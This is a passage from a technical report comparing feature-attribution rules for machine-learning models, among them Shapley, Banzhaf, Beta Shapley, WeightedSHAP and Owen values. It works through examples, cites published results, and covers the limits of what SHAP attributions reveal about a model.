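The last step can be checked with three features. In a game worth 1 only when all three are present, each feature gets the weight on joining the other two, so efficiency makes that weight 1/3. In a game that needs only two of the features, each of those two gets that 1/3 plus the weight on joining the other one alone. Efficiency requires this total to be 1/2, so the second weight is 1/6. The weight on joining the empty coalition must then be 1/3.

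*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) describes a simple way to construct semivalues. A feature's attribution is the average amount it adds when a probability t is drawn and each of the other features is included with probability t. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the result is the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, and if t is always 1, it is leave-one-out.

They also prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game are identical. Efficiency therefore selects the Shapley value by fixing the total, and a different condition on the total can uniquely select another semivalue. For the Banzhaf value, *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls this condition the total power property. It sets the total to the sum of all marginal contributions in the game divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is hard to defend except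 as a description of the Banzhaf value.

The same thing happens with some rules that aren't semivalues. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) score features using the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a model's output. Suppose a model outputs yes when B is true and at least one of A1 and A2 is true. When all three are true, the minimal sets are {B, A1} and {B, A2}. The Holler-Packel index counts the sets that contain each feature, so B gets 2, while A1 and A2 get 1 each. The Deegan-Packel index divides one unit equally within each set, so B gets 1, while A1 and A2 get 1/2 each. Both indices satisfy the same versions of symmetry, dummy and monotonicity, and each is unique once the analyst chooses what the scores must add up to.

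### The Banzhaf value and 2-efficiency

The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed his index in the 1960s to measure power in weighted voting. As an attribution rule, it gives every coalition the same weight:

β_i(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and most coalitions are medium-sized, so those get most of the weight. With 20 features, coalitions of 6 to 13 other features get 94% of the weight, compared with 40% under the Shapley value.

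In 1988 the game theorist Ehud Lehrer replaced efficiency with 2-efficiency. Suppose features i and j merge into one player that is either present or absent as a whole. Under 2-efficiency, the merged player gets exactly what i and j got together. To see why the Banzhaf value has this property, take any coalition S of the other features and write Si for S with i added:

½·[v(Si) − v(S) + v(Sij) − v(Sj)] + ½·[v(Sj) − v(S) + v(Sij) − v(Si)] = v(Sij) − v(S)

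The first bracket contains i's contributions with j absent and present, and the second contains j's contributions with i absent and present. The middle terms cancel, leaving the merged player's contribution.

The Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and 2-efficiency. Suppose a game is worth 1 when k particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. Merging two of those features gives the same kind of game with k − 1 features. By symmetry and 2-efficiency, each of the two gets half of the merged feature's share. Each feature's share is therefore 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, whereas the Shapley value gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

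In the copied-feature model 12·B·max(A1, A2), with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, B adds 12 to three of the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 9. A1 adds 12 only when B is present and A2 is absent, so its value is 3, as is A2's. The copies' values sum to 6, the same as A's value before it was copied, whereas their Shapley values sum to only 4. But the Banzhaf values of all three features sum to 15, although the prediction is 12.

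A formula in *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains the extra 3 units. In this game, the average value of a coalition is 0 with zero or one feature, 8 with two and 12 with three, so adding each feature raises the average by 0, 8 and 4 in turn. The Shapley total counts each increase once, which gives 12. With three features, the Banzhaf total counts the middle increase 1.5 times and the other two 0.75 times each, which gives 12 + 3 = 15.

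The total can also be far too small. If a model multiplies ten features and its output goes from 0 to 100, each feature's Banzhaf value is 100/512, or about 0.2, and all ten add up to about 2. An analyst could rescale the values to match the prediction, but the rescaled values no longer satisfy 2-efficiency. In the copied-feature example, they are 7.2 for B and 2.4 for each copy, so the two copies total 4.8 units instead of A's 6.

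The protection against copying is also limited to two identical columns, because 2-efficiency is about merging pairs. With k identical columns, each adds something only when the other k − 1 are absent, so together they get k/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the original credit, which is all of it for two columns, three quarters for three and half for four. Also, 2-efficiency doesn't keep the other features' credit fixed. Copying A raises B's credit from 6 to 9 in the product and lowers it from 6 to 3 in 12·max(A, B). Both changes are larger than under the Shapley value, where B ends up with 8 and 4.

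### Banzhaf values for tree models

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, compared the two rules on four datasets, ranging from 506 rows of house prices to 1.5 million flights. For each dataset they trained a boosted ensemble with trees of depth 4 to 10, and a single decision tree with a maximum depth of 10 to 100. They measured disagreement by the average number of swaps needed to turn one rule's top ten features into the other's.

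| Data and model | Swaps in the top ten | Time for Banzhaf | Time for the SHAP package |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, boosted | 1.05 | 0.48 s | 0.63 s |
| Health survey, boosted | 0.34 | 50 s | 2 min 56 s |
| Health insurance, boosted | 0.73 | 24 s | 1 min 9 s |
| Flight delays, boosted | 3.08 | 13 min | 1 h 50 min |
| House prices, single tree | 1.73 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s |
| Health survey, single tree | 4.33 | 3.6 s | 43 s |
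| Health insurance, single tree | 6.79 | 4 min 55 s | 30 min 55 s |
| Flight delays, single tree | 6.39 | 14 min | 5 h 9 min |

Part of the difference in time comes from the code. The paper's own implementation of the SHAP package's algorithm took 48 minutes on the boosted flight model. The rest comes from how the two values weight coalitions. Each leaf's contribution is a product with one factor for each feature on its path. Since the Banzhaf value includes features independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the algorithm needs to keep only one number as it moves down the tree. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so the algorithm has to keep a separate number for every size.

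The simpler Banzhaf calculation is also more numerically accurate. Karczmarz and colleagues built artificial trees in which only one feature has a nonzero attribution. At a depth of about 50, rounding errors overwhelmed the Shapley results but were negligible in the Banzhaf results.

They had expected the two rules to rank features identically, and they attribute the large disagreements in deep trees mainly to these rounding errors. Two implementations of the Shapley value also disagreed badly with each other on one prediction, which is some evidence for this explanation. But the rules should diverge in deep trees even with exact arithmetic, because each feature in a ten-feature interaction gets 1/10 of it under the Shapley value and 1/512 under the Banzhaf value.

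Average importance over a dataset was much more similar across the rules, and a theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose every combination of yes-or-no features is equally common, and switching a given feature on always moves the output in the same direction. Then that feature's average absolute attribution under marginal removal is the same for any fixed nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, in the model x1·x2 it is 1/4 for each feature. The theorem doesn't cover individual predictions, so two rules with matching importance charts may still disagree about one applicant.

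Karczmarz and colleagues recommend Banzhaf values for tree models in general. Their results support this for ranking the features of shallow ensembles, where Banzhaf and Shapley values mostly agree and Banzhaf values are faster to compute. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also describes the rankings as often similar in practice, but uses Shapley values for its attributions.

### Data valuation with noisy scores

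The strongest case for the Banzhaf value comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training usually involves randomness, so training twice on the same examples gives different accuracies. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. For a sample of 20 images, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

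The Shapley value is more sensitive to such errors than the Banzhaf value because it relies heavily on a few coalitions. With ten players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition gets a tenth of the weight, and its contribution to the coalition of the other nine gets another tenth. Errors in those few values therefore have a large effect on the result. If every coalition's value has an independent error of 1 point, the typical error is 0.22 points in an exactly computed Shapley value and 0.06 in a Banzhaf value.

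Wang and Jia prove a worst-case version of this. They consider two players, one of which adds at least τ more than the other on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the coalition values that can reverse the two players' ranking, where size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With n players, the margin is τ for leave-one-out and τ·2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. With ten players, the Banzhaf margin is 16τ and the Shapley margin is 5.8τ.

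Without noise, all semivalues order such pairs the same way. The theorem therefore identifies the rule that best preserves that order under noise. It can't establish which rule correctly orders two players when one adds more to small coalitions and the other adds more to large ones.

The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate, because it equals the average value of coalitions that contain i minus the average value of those that don't. The same random sample of coalitions can therefore be used for every player. Simple sampling of marginal contributions uses separate coalitions for each player, so it requires about n times as many. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) adapts the regression approach of Kernel SHAP to estimate Banzhaf values for feature attribution, and checks the estimates against exact values from tree models.

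Wang and Jia also tested whether the values are useful, with neural networks on 13 datasets. When they sampled training examples in proportion to their values, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11. The gains were often small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf values, 63.5% with Shapley values and 60.9% with equal sampling. In a second test, they flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. The Banzhaf value was best on only 6 of the 13 and did worse than the Shapley value on 4. Wang and Jia call this the best overall performance, which is fair only in the sense that no other method was best on more datasets.

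This evidence applies to feature attribution only when the game is noisy. A tree ensemble always gives the same output for the same input, so under baseline removal the game has no noise. A language model that answers the same prompt differently each time is much closer to the noisy case.

### Weights chosen by performance

Kwon and Zou let the analyst choose how much weight to give small and large coalitions. In Beta Shapley, the probability t follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small coalitions, and raising β moves it towards large ones. In the copied-feature game, B gets 12 times the chance that at least one copy is present, and each copy gets 12 times the chance that B is present and the other copy is absent.

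| Rule | B | Each copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1, 1) | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 11.2 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| Banzhaf | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Beta Shapley was designed for data valuation, where one more example hardly changes a model already trained on thousands. The example's effect on a large coalition is therefore mostly noise. In tests with 200 examples, Kwon and Zou could no longer distinguish correctly labeled examples from those with flipped labels by their contributions to coalitions of more than about 150.

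They compared several weightings on 15 datasets using logistic regression, and the best one depended on the task. For finding flipped labels, Beta(16, 1) had an average F1 score of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. (F1 is 1 if a method flags exactly the mislabelled examples.) When they trained on a quarter of the data, chosen by value, accuracy was 75.7% for Beta(16, 1), 74.9% for the Shapley value and 72.2% for random selection. But when they removed the worst examples one by one from the full dataset, the Shapley value did slightly better.

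In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) apply the idea to single predictions. Their method computes each feature's average contribution at every coalition size, under conditional removal. It then weights these averages, using the weights that score best on a performance measure the user chooses. In their experiments, they rank the features by absolute attribution, reveal them one at a time, and after each step record the gap between the prediction and the model's average output given the revealed features. The measure is the sum of these gaps, and smaller is better.

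One of their settings is the model 1.5·x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. For the explicand (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5 and the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so x2 ranks first by magnitude. But x1 should rank first if the measure is how close each feature alone comes to the prediction. Knowing only x1 gives an estimate of 2.1, which is 2.6 away from the prediction, while knowing only x2 gives −3.8, which is 3.3 away.

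With two features, however, leave-one-out always gives the best ranking on this measure, because the gap that remains after revealing one feature is the other's leave-one-out contribution, apart from its sign. The Shapley value's failure in this example is therefore due as much to the choice of measure as to a fault in the rule.

In a simulation with 100 correlated features, the average sum of gaps was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 1.65 for the Shapley value. WeightedSHAP also did better on eight real datasets with boosted trees. But it can't do worse than the Shapley value on the chosen measure if it computes that measure exactly, because it picks from 13 sets of weights that include Shapley's. Its rankings also helped predict the real outcomes with fewer features, which is somewhat more informative, although that test also reveals features in ranked order.

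Kwon and Zou justify dropping efficiency by pointing out that multiplying every attribution by a constant doesn't change the ranking. This shows only that attributions used for ranking don't have to sum to a particular total. Their methods also change the relative weights of the coalitions, which can change the ranking, so the new weights need a separate justification. The experiments provide one for tasks with a measurable goal.

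Choosing weights by performance also undermines the uniqueness argument because it can break linearity. For any fixed weights, the attributions are a semivalue and satisfy linearity. If the weights depend on the model or the prediction, an analyst might explain one tree with weights that favour small coalitions and another with weights that favour large ones, and the attributions need not add up to those for the sum of the two trees. WeightedSHAP can therefore lose linearity as well as efficiency, even though every candidate it considers is linear. There is also no agreed measure for evaluating attributions, as the WeightedSHAP paper acknowledges, so another user could reasonably choose a different measure and get different numbers.

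### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a different rule that keeps efficiency and accounts for some players belonging together. The analyst first divides the features into groups. As *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it, the groups then play a game among themselves, and a second game within each group divides its payoff among its members. The Shapley value determines the payoffs in both games.

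An equivalent description uses orderings. The Owen value averages marginal contributions over the orderings in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. As a formula:

ω_i(v) = Σ_T Σ_K w(T)·w(K)·[v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K)]

T is a collection of other groups, Q contains all the features in those groups, and K is a set of features from i's own group. The weights are ordinary Shapley weights, with w(T) based on the number of groups and w(K) on the size of i's group. The result is the Shapley value if every feature is its own group or if all features form a single group.

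Efficiency, linearity and dummy stay the same, but two conditions replace symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two interchangeable features in the same group get equal attributions.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups that add the same value to every collection of other groups get equal totals.

Uniqueness follows by the same method as for the Shapley value. For a game worth 1 when every feature in a given set is present and 0 otherwise, the axioms require an equal split among the groups that have features in the set, then an equal split of each group's share among its features in the set. Linearity extends this to all games.

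In the copied-feature example, putting A1 and A2 in one group restores the split of 6 and 6, and the Owen value then gives each copy 3. The next table shows how the attributions under the three rules change as the number of copies grows.

| Columns of A | B and all of A, Shapley | B and all of A, Banzhaf | B and all of A, Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 9, 6 | 6, 6 |
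| 3 | 9, 3 | 10.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |
| 4 | 9.6, 2.4 | 11.25, 3 | 6, 6 |

The Owen value does not preserve symmetry between features in different groups. In 12·max(A1, A2, B), all three columns are interchangeable, but if A1 and A2 are grouped together, the Owen value gives 6 to B and 3 each to A1 and A2. This split is right if A1 and A2 record the same fact, but hard to justify if they are separate facts that the analyst happened to group together.

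The Owen values of a group's members add up to what the group would get as a single player, so computing them is only worth the extra work if someone needs the split inside the group. With 20 features in five groups of four, treating the groups as players takes 32 coalition values, the Owen value takes 1,152, and the ordinary Shapley value takes more than a million.

The Banzhaf-Owen value is a grouped version of the Banzhaf value. With four copies of A in the product, the grouping lets B keep its original 6. Each copy gets only 0.75, however, because the lack of efficiency still reduces the copies' total, here to 3.

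### How the grouping changes the answer

The SHAP library's partition explainer uses Owen values with nested groups. It needs a tree that joins features step by step, such as a clustering of correlated columns, neighbouring words in a text or adjacent regions of an image. The explainer passes credit down the tree, dividing it at each split as if the branches were players. If the tree is balanced, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. *ShapBPT* (2026) writes out this recursive calculation for images, reports finding no earlier published version of it, and builds the tree of regions from each image's content.

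Attributions can depend as much on the tree as on the model. In the product 60·x1·x2·x3·x4, all four features play the same role. A tree that first separates {x1, x2} from {x3, x4} gives each feature 15, while a tree that splits off x1, then x2, then x3 gives 30, 15, 7.5 and 7.5. Both sets of values sum to 60, as efficiency requires, so checking the total can't show that the second result comes from the shape of the tree.

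Even a single level of grouping has a visible effect on the report's first worked example, 2·x1 + 4·x1·x2 + 6·x1·x2·x3:

| Groups | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| {x1}, {x2, x3} | 7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| {x1, x2}, {x3} | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| {x1, x3}, {x2} | 5.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

Feature x3 gets twice as much in the third row as in the second. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. A user comparing two partition explanations should check that they came from the same tree, especially if the software built a new one for each input.

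Instead of requiring groups chosen in advance, Shapley Sets separates features into sets that don't interact with each other in the game and assigns credit to each whole set. This makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the method doesn't divide credit among the features within a set. In the copied-feature product, all three columns interact, so the method would put them in a single set worth 12 and would not separate B from A.

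### Which rule to use

If someone needs to account for a prediction in points or dollars, efficiency matters and the choice is between the Shapley and Owen values. The Owen value is better when the groups are clear before anyone sees the attributions, as with the columns of one categorical feature or two records of the same temperature. Without such groups, an analyst who uses the Shapley value at least doesn't have to defend a grouping.

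The Banzhaf value suits rankings in noisy games with many players, such as training examples or parts of a prompt to a language model. It also suits deep trees, where rounding errors can make the usual Shapley algorithms inaccurate. Readers shouldn't add up Banzhaf values or compare them with the prediction. Beta Shapley and WeightedSHAP are reasonable when the attributions serve a task with a measurable result, such as finding wrong labels, and the analyst can check the weights on data not used to choose them.

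Some recently proposed principles don't help with this choice. Naudot and colleagues consider one called success, which requires at least one feature to get a nonzero score unless every coalition is worth 0. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values all violate it. For instance, suppose there are three features, and every coalition is worth 1 except the empty and full ones, which are worth 0. Each feature's positive and negative contributions cancel, so all three get 0 under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. All three values satisfy the principle when adding a feature never lowers a coalition's worth.

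The amount of computation required may also become a weaker reason to prefer one rule. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the main error of many existing estimators depends on how they sample coalitions and on the simple function that they explicitly or implicitly use to approximate the game. Their method tunes both and had lower error than existing estimators for a range of probabilistic values with the same number of evaluations. Their formulas apply a rule's weights only after the model has run, so an analyst can reweight one broad sample of coalitions to estimate the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and others. The analyst can then check whether a ranking depends on the rule with little extra computation. But the analyst can also easily try several rules and report the most convenient one,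 so an auditor should ask the analyst to name the rule in advance.

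## What a user can infer from attributions that satisfy the axioms

The axioms support fewer of the conclusions people commonly draw from attributions than one might expect, even when the attributions are exact. Readers of an explanation often conclude that a feature with an attribution of zero doesn't matter, that a larger attribution means more influence, or that a positive attribution means increasing the feature would raise the prediction. Auditors also use attributions to decide whether a model relies on a sensitive feature such as sex.

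### A zero does not mean that a feature is unused

The dummy axiom has no converse. A feature can get zero and still change the output, as the applicant's sex did in the admissions model. The simplest case is exclusive-or, a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. With the explicand (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the game is:

| Features present | Input to the model | Value |
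|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1) | 0 |

Each feature contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so both get a Shapley value of 0. Yet changing either one alone flips the prediction from 0 to 1. A user can't detect this from the total, because the explicand and the baseline have the same output and the attributions correctly add up to 0. The Banzhaf value is also 0 for both features, while leave-one-out gives each −1.

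*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules as features and inferred that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on its measure of patient survival. That may be true, but the values alone don't establish it. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but two large effects in opposite directions can still mostly cancel and leave a small attribution.

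### Checking whether a model uses a sensitive feature

Such cancellations can persist even when an auditor looks at many people instead of one. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give an example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. The data points lie on a ring, and a feature's Shapley value under marginal removal is 0 at every one of them, although the output clearly varies with the feature.

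Three equally common kinds of applicant are enough to produce the same effect. In the table below, x1 is a sensitive feature with three categories, and the last three rows show combinations that never occur in the data.

| x1 | x2 | In the data | Output | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
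| 1 | 2 | no | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | no | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two applicants differ only in x1 and get opposite outputs, but x1 gets no credit for either. All the credit goes to x2, which is the same for both. For the first applicant, marginal removal combines x1 = 1 with x2 = 2 a third of the time, which gives an average output of 1. Feature x1 therefore contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, which average to 0. Since no applicant has both x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the model's builder can freely choose the output for that combination. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention earlier work by Slack and others that used outputs outside the data to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

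Including the missing combinations fixes the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, under marginal removal, a feature gets 0 for every combination of the values in the data if and only if the model ignores the feature on all those combinations. In practice, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data separately, compute attributions for the shuffled rows and average their absolute values for each feature.

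The paper also proves a version of this result for averages that are small but not zero. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. This guarantee is weak. With ten features, an average of 0.0001 only ensures a mean squared error below 0.01, which is a typical error of up to 0.1. The error is also measured on the shuffled rows, not the real ones. The paper says that there are better ways to discard features.

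A simpler test for direct use of the feature, for an auditor who can run the model, is to change only that feature and compare the outputs. Switching the first applicant's x1 from 1 to 2 changes the output.

A nonzero attribution is better evidence of whether the model uses a feature than a zero is, because under baseline or marginal removal only features that the model uses can have nonzero attributions. Under conditional removal, a feature that the model doesn't use can also have a nonzero attribution.

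### The sign does not tell which way to change an input

Suppose a linear credit model subtracts 2 points for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant owes $3,000, and the average applicant owes $5,000. Under marginal removal, her debt gets an attribution of −2·3 + 2·5 = 4. The positive sign is correct because her below-average debt raises her score relative to the average, but borrowing more would lower her score.

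For a linear model, a user can recover the direction of a feature's effect by dividing its attribution by the difference between her value and the average. If the attribution is 4, her value is 3 and the average is 5, this gives 4/(3 − 5) = −2, the model's coefficient. The same calculation can give the wrong sign for a curved model, such as 2x² − x, where x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. At x = 1 the output is 1 and the average output is 4/3, so the attribution is −1/3. Dividing by 1 − 0 gives −1/3, but the model's slope at that point is 3.

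Bilodeau and colleagues study models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. With n = 2 and the three values of x above, the figure is 31%. The general result seems to require that the reference inputs average 0, a condition the paper's statement omits.

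### The impossibility theorems

Interpreting the attributions more cleverly doesn't solve the problem in general. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value. She sees only the attributions and must choose between two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Her method of choosing may include randomness, such as a coin toss.

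Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she chooses the second when it is true. Both are worst-case values over all models that behave in the given way. Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second answer with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no test based on the output of a complete and linear attribution method can achieve a higher sum.

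"Complete" is another name for efficiency, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. "Linear" is narrower than the linearity axiom. It applies only to models that are sums of single-feature functions, and it requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

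The theorem also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either candidate behaviour inside that range with any continuation outside it made of two linear pieces. Moderately sized ReLU neural networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy the second assumption.

The proof changes the model only far from the explicand. Suppose the explicand is 0, half of the reference inputs are −2 and half are 2, and the user asks about changes of up to 1. Each model below connects its five points with straight lines.

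| Model near 0 | At −2 | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| falling | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| rising | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| falling | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3 |

By efficiency, the attribution is the output at 0 minus the average of the outputs at −2 and 2. Between −1 and 1, only the output at 0 affects it. The first two models both have an attribution of 3, so a user who sees a 3 has to treat them alike, and a rule that makes her more likely to be right about one makes her more likely to be wrong about the other.

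These models use only one feature, so the argument doesn't depend on symmetry. Dropping efficiency doesn't help much either. Under marginal removal, the Banzhaf value of the only feature a model uses equals its Shapley value, so the table also applies to Banzhaf values. Conditional removal isn't linear in the required sense when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that case.

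The result limits what a user can guarantee from the axioms alone. A real credit model is unlikely to reverse direction just beyond an applicant's income, and a user who knows this can learn more from the applicant's attributions, but that inference rests on knowledge about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient, which is the model's slope at the explicand, can detect with certainty whether a feature has an appreciable effect when the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing for such small changes, because they compare the explicand with reference inputs that may be far away.

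### Experiments and a direct alternative

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether the same problem arises with trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. The two tasks were to tell whether raising the feature led to a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

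SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image results are weaker evidence about Shapley values, because the software approximated them by hiding groups of pixels.

The first task also puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. It predicts that raising a feature will help if its attribution exceeds a threshold, regardless of whether the feature's value is above or below its average. As the debt example shows, this can fail even for a linear model, where the attributions are enough to recover every coefficient. Ignoring which side of the baseline a value is on may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average.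 No value is below the minimum, so for a linear model the sign of the attribution then matches the sign of the coefficient. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but it doesn't test the best way, which takes into account whether the value is above or below average.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on nearby inputs. Suppose an auditor asks whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by at least 0.01, and she knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If such a change exists, the output must differ from its original value on at least a fifth of the interval. Eleven runs at random points in the interval then have a 91% chance of finding a difference, and a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially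 with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of over 90%.

This advice seems right for anyone who can run the model, but a rejected applicant usually can't, and she is the person most likely to receive an attribution instead.

### How much SHAP values reveal about a model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They assume the user knows the model's general type and its prediction for the input being explained. They call an explanation informative if the models that remain possible after it are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the models that were possible before.

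By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Under marginal removal, SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never shares an exact value with that input. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs for a sample of other people without changing the SHAP values.

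SHAP values are also uninformative for a sum of deep trees that each use one feature, even though they correctly report how far each tree's output is from its average. "Uninformative" here means that the explanation of one person's prediction doesn't restrict how the model could treat other people.

SHAP values become informative if the trees have limited depth, but the proof uses only the sum of the attributions, which reveals the average prediction through the efficiency axiom. By the same standard, publishing the average prediction without any attributions would also count as informative.

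Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their current form, are appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. They suggest that developers also disclose how simple the model is, or report explanations that hold for a whole region around the input being explained.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

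The size of an attribution can also mislead. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values can give more importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The paper proves that the relevant features are exactly those that appear in some minimal change to the input that alters the prediction.

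Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a classifier with three features. Features x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and x3 is 0, 1 or 2. The classes are labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the input being explained is (1, 1, 2). The classifier predicts 1 exactly when x1 is 1, so x1 alone guarantees the prediction, and x2 and x3 are irrelevant.

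When x1 is 0, the prediction depends on the other two features. It is always 0 if x3 is 2. Of the two remaining values of x3, one leads to a prediction of 0, and the other leads to 4 if x2 is 0 and to 7 if x2 is 1. If all twelve inputs are equally common, the game is:

| Features present | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| x2 | 5/3 |
| x3 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 |
| any set that includes x1 | 1 |

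The attributions are:

- x1: (1/3)·(−5/12) + (1/6)·(−2/3) + (1/6)·(1/2) + (1/3)·(1/2) = 0
- x2: (1/3)·(1/4) + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1/12
- x3: (1/3)·(−11/12) + (1/6)·(−7/6) + 0 + 0 = −1/2

The only relevant feature, x1, gets an attribution of 0, while both irrelevant features get nonzero attributions. Adding x1 raises the average if x3 is already present and lowers it otherwise, so these effects cancel, as they do in exclusive-or.

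One weakness of this example is that it averages class labels as if they were amounts. If class 7 had the label 8, x1's attribution would be −1/18. But the same problem with attributions also occurs when the output is a quantity. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a model that outputs 1 if x1 is 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. With the explicand (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, although changing x2 alone would leave the output at 1.

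### A different game for the same rule

The 2025 paper doesn't blame the Shapley value. It keeps the formula and changes the game, and it proposes several replacements. In one of them, a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A feature's score is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In another, a coalition's value is the probability that the prediction stays the same when its features keep their values and the others vary at random. For the three-feature classifier, the scores are:

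| Value of a coalition | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average prediction | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 | −5/12 |
| probability of the same prediction | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 if the prediction is guaranteed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the exclusive-or example, the guarantee game gives each feature 1/2, which fits the fact that changing either one changes the output.

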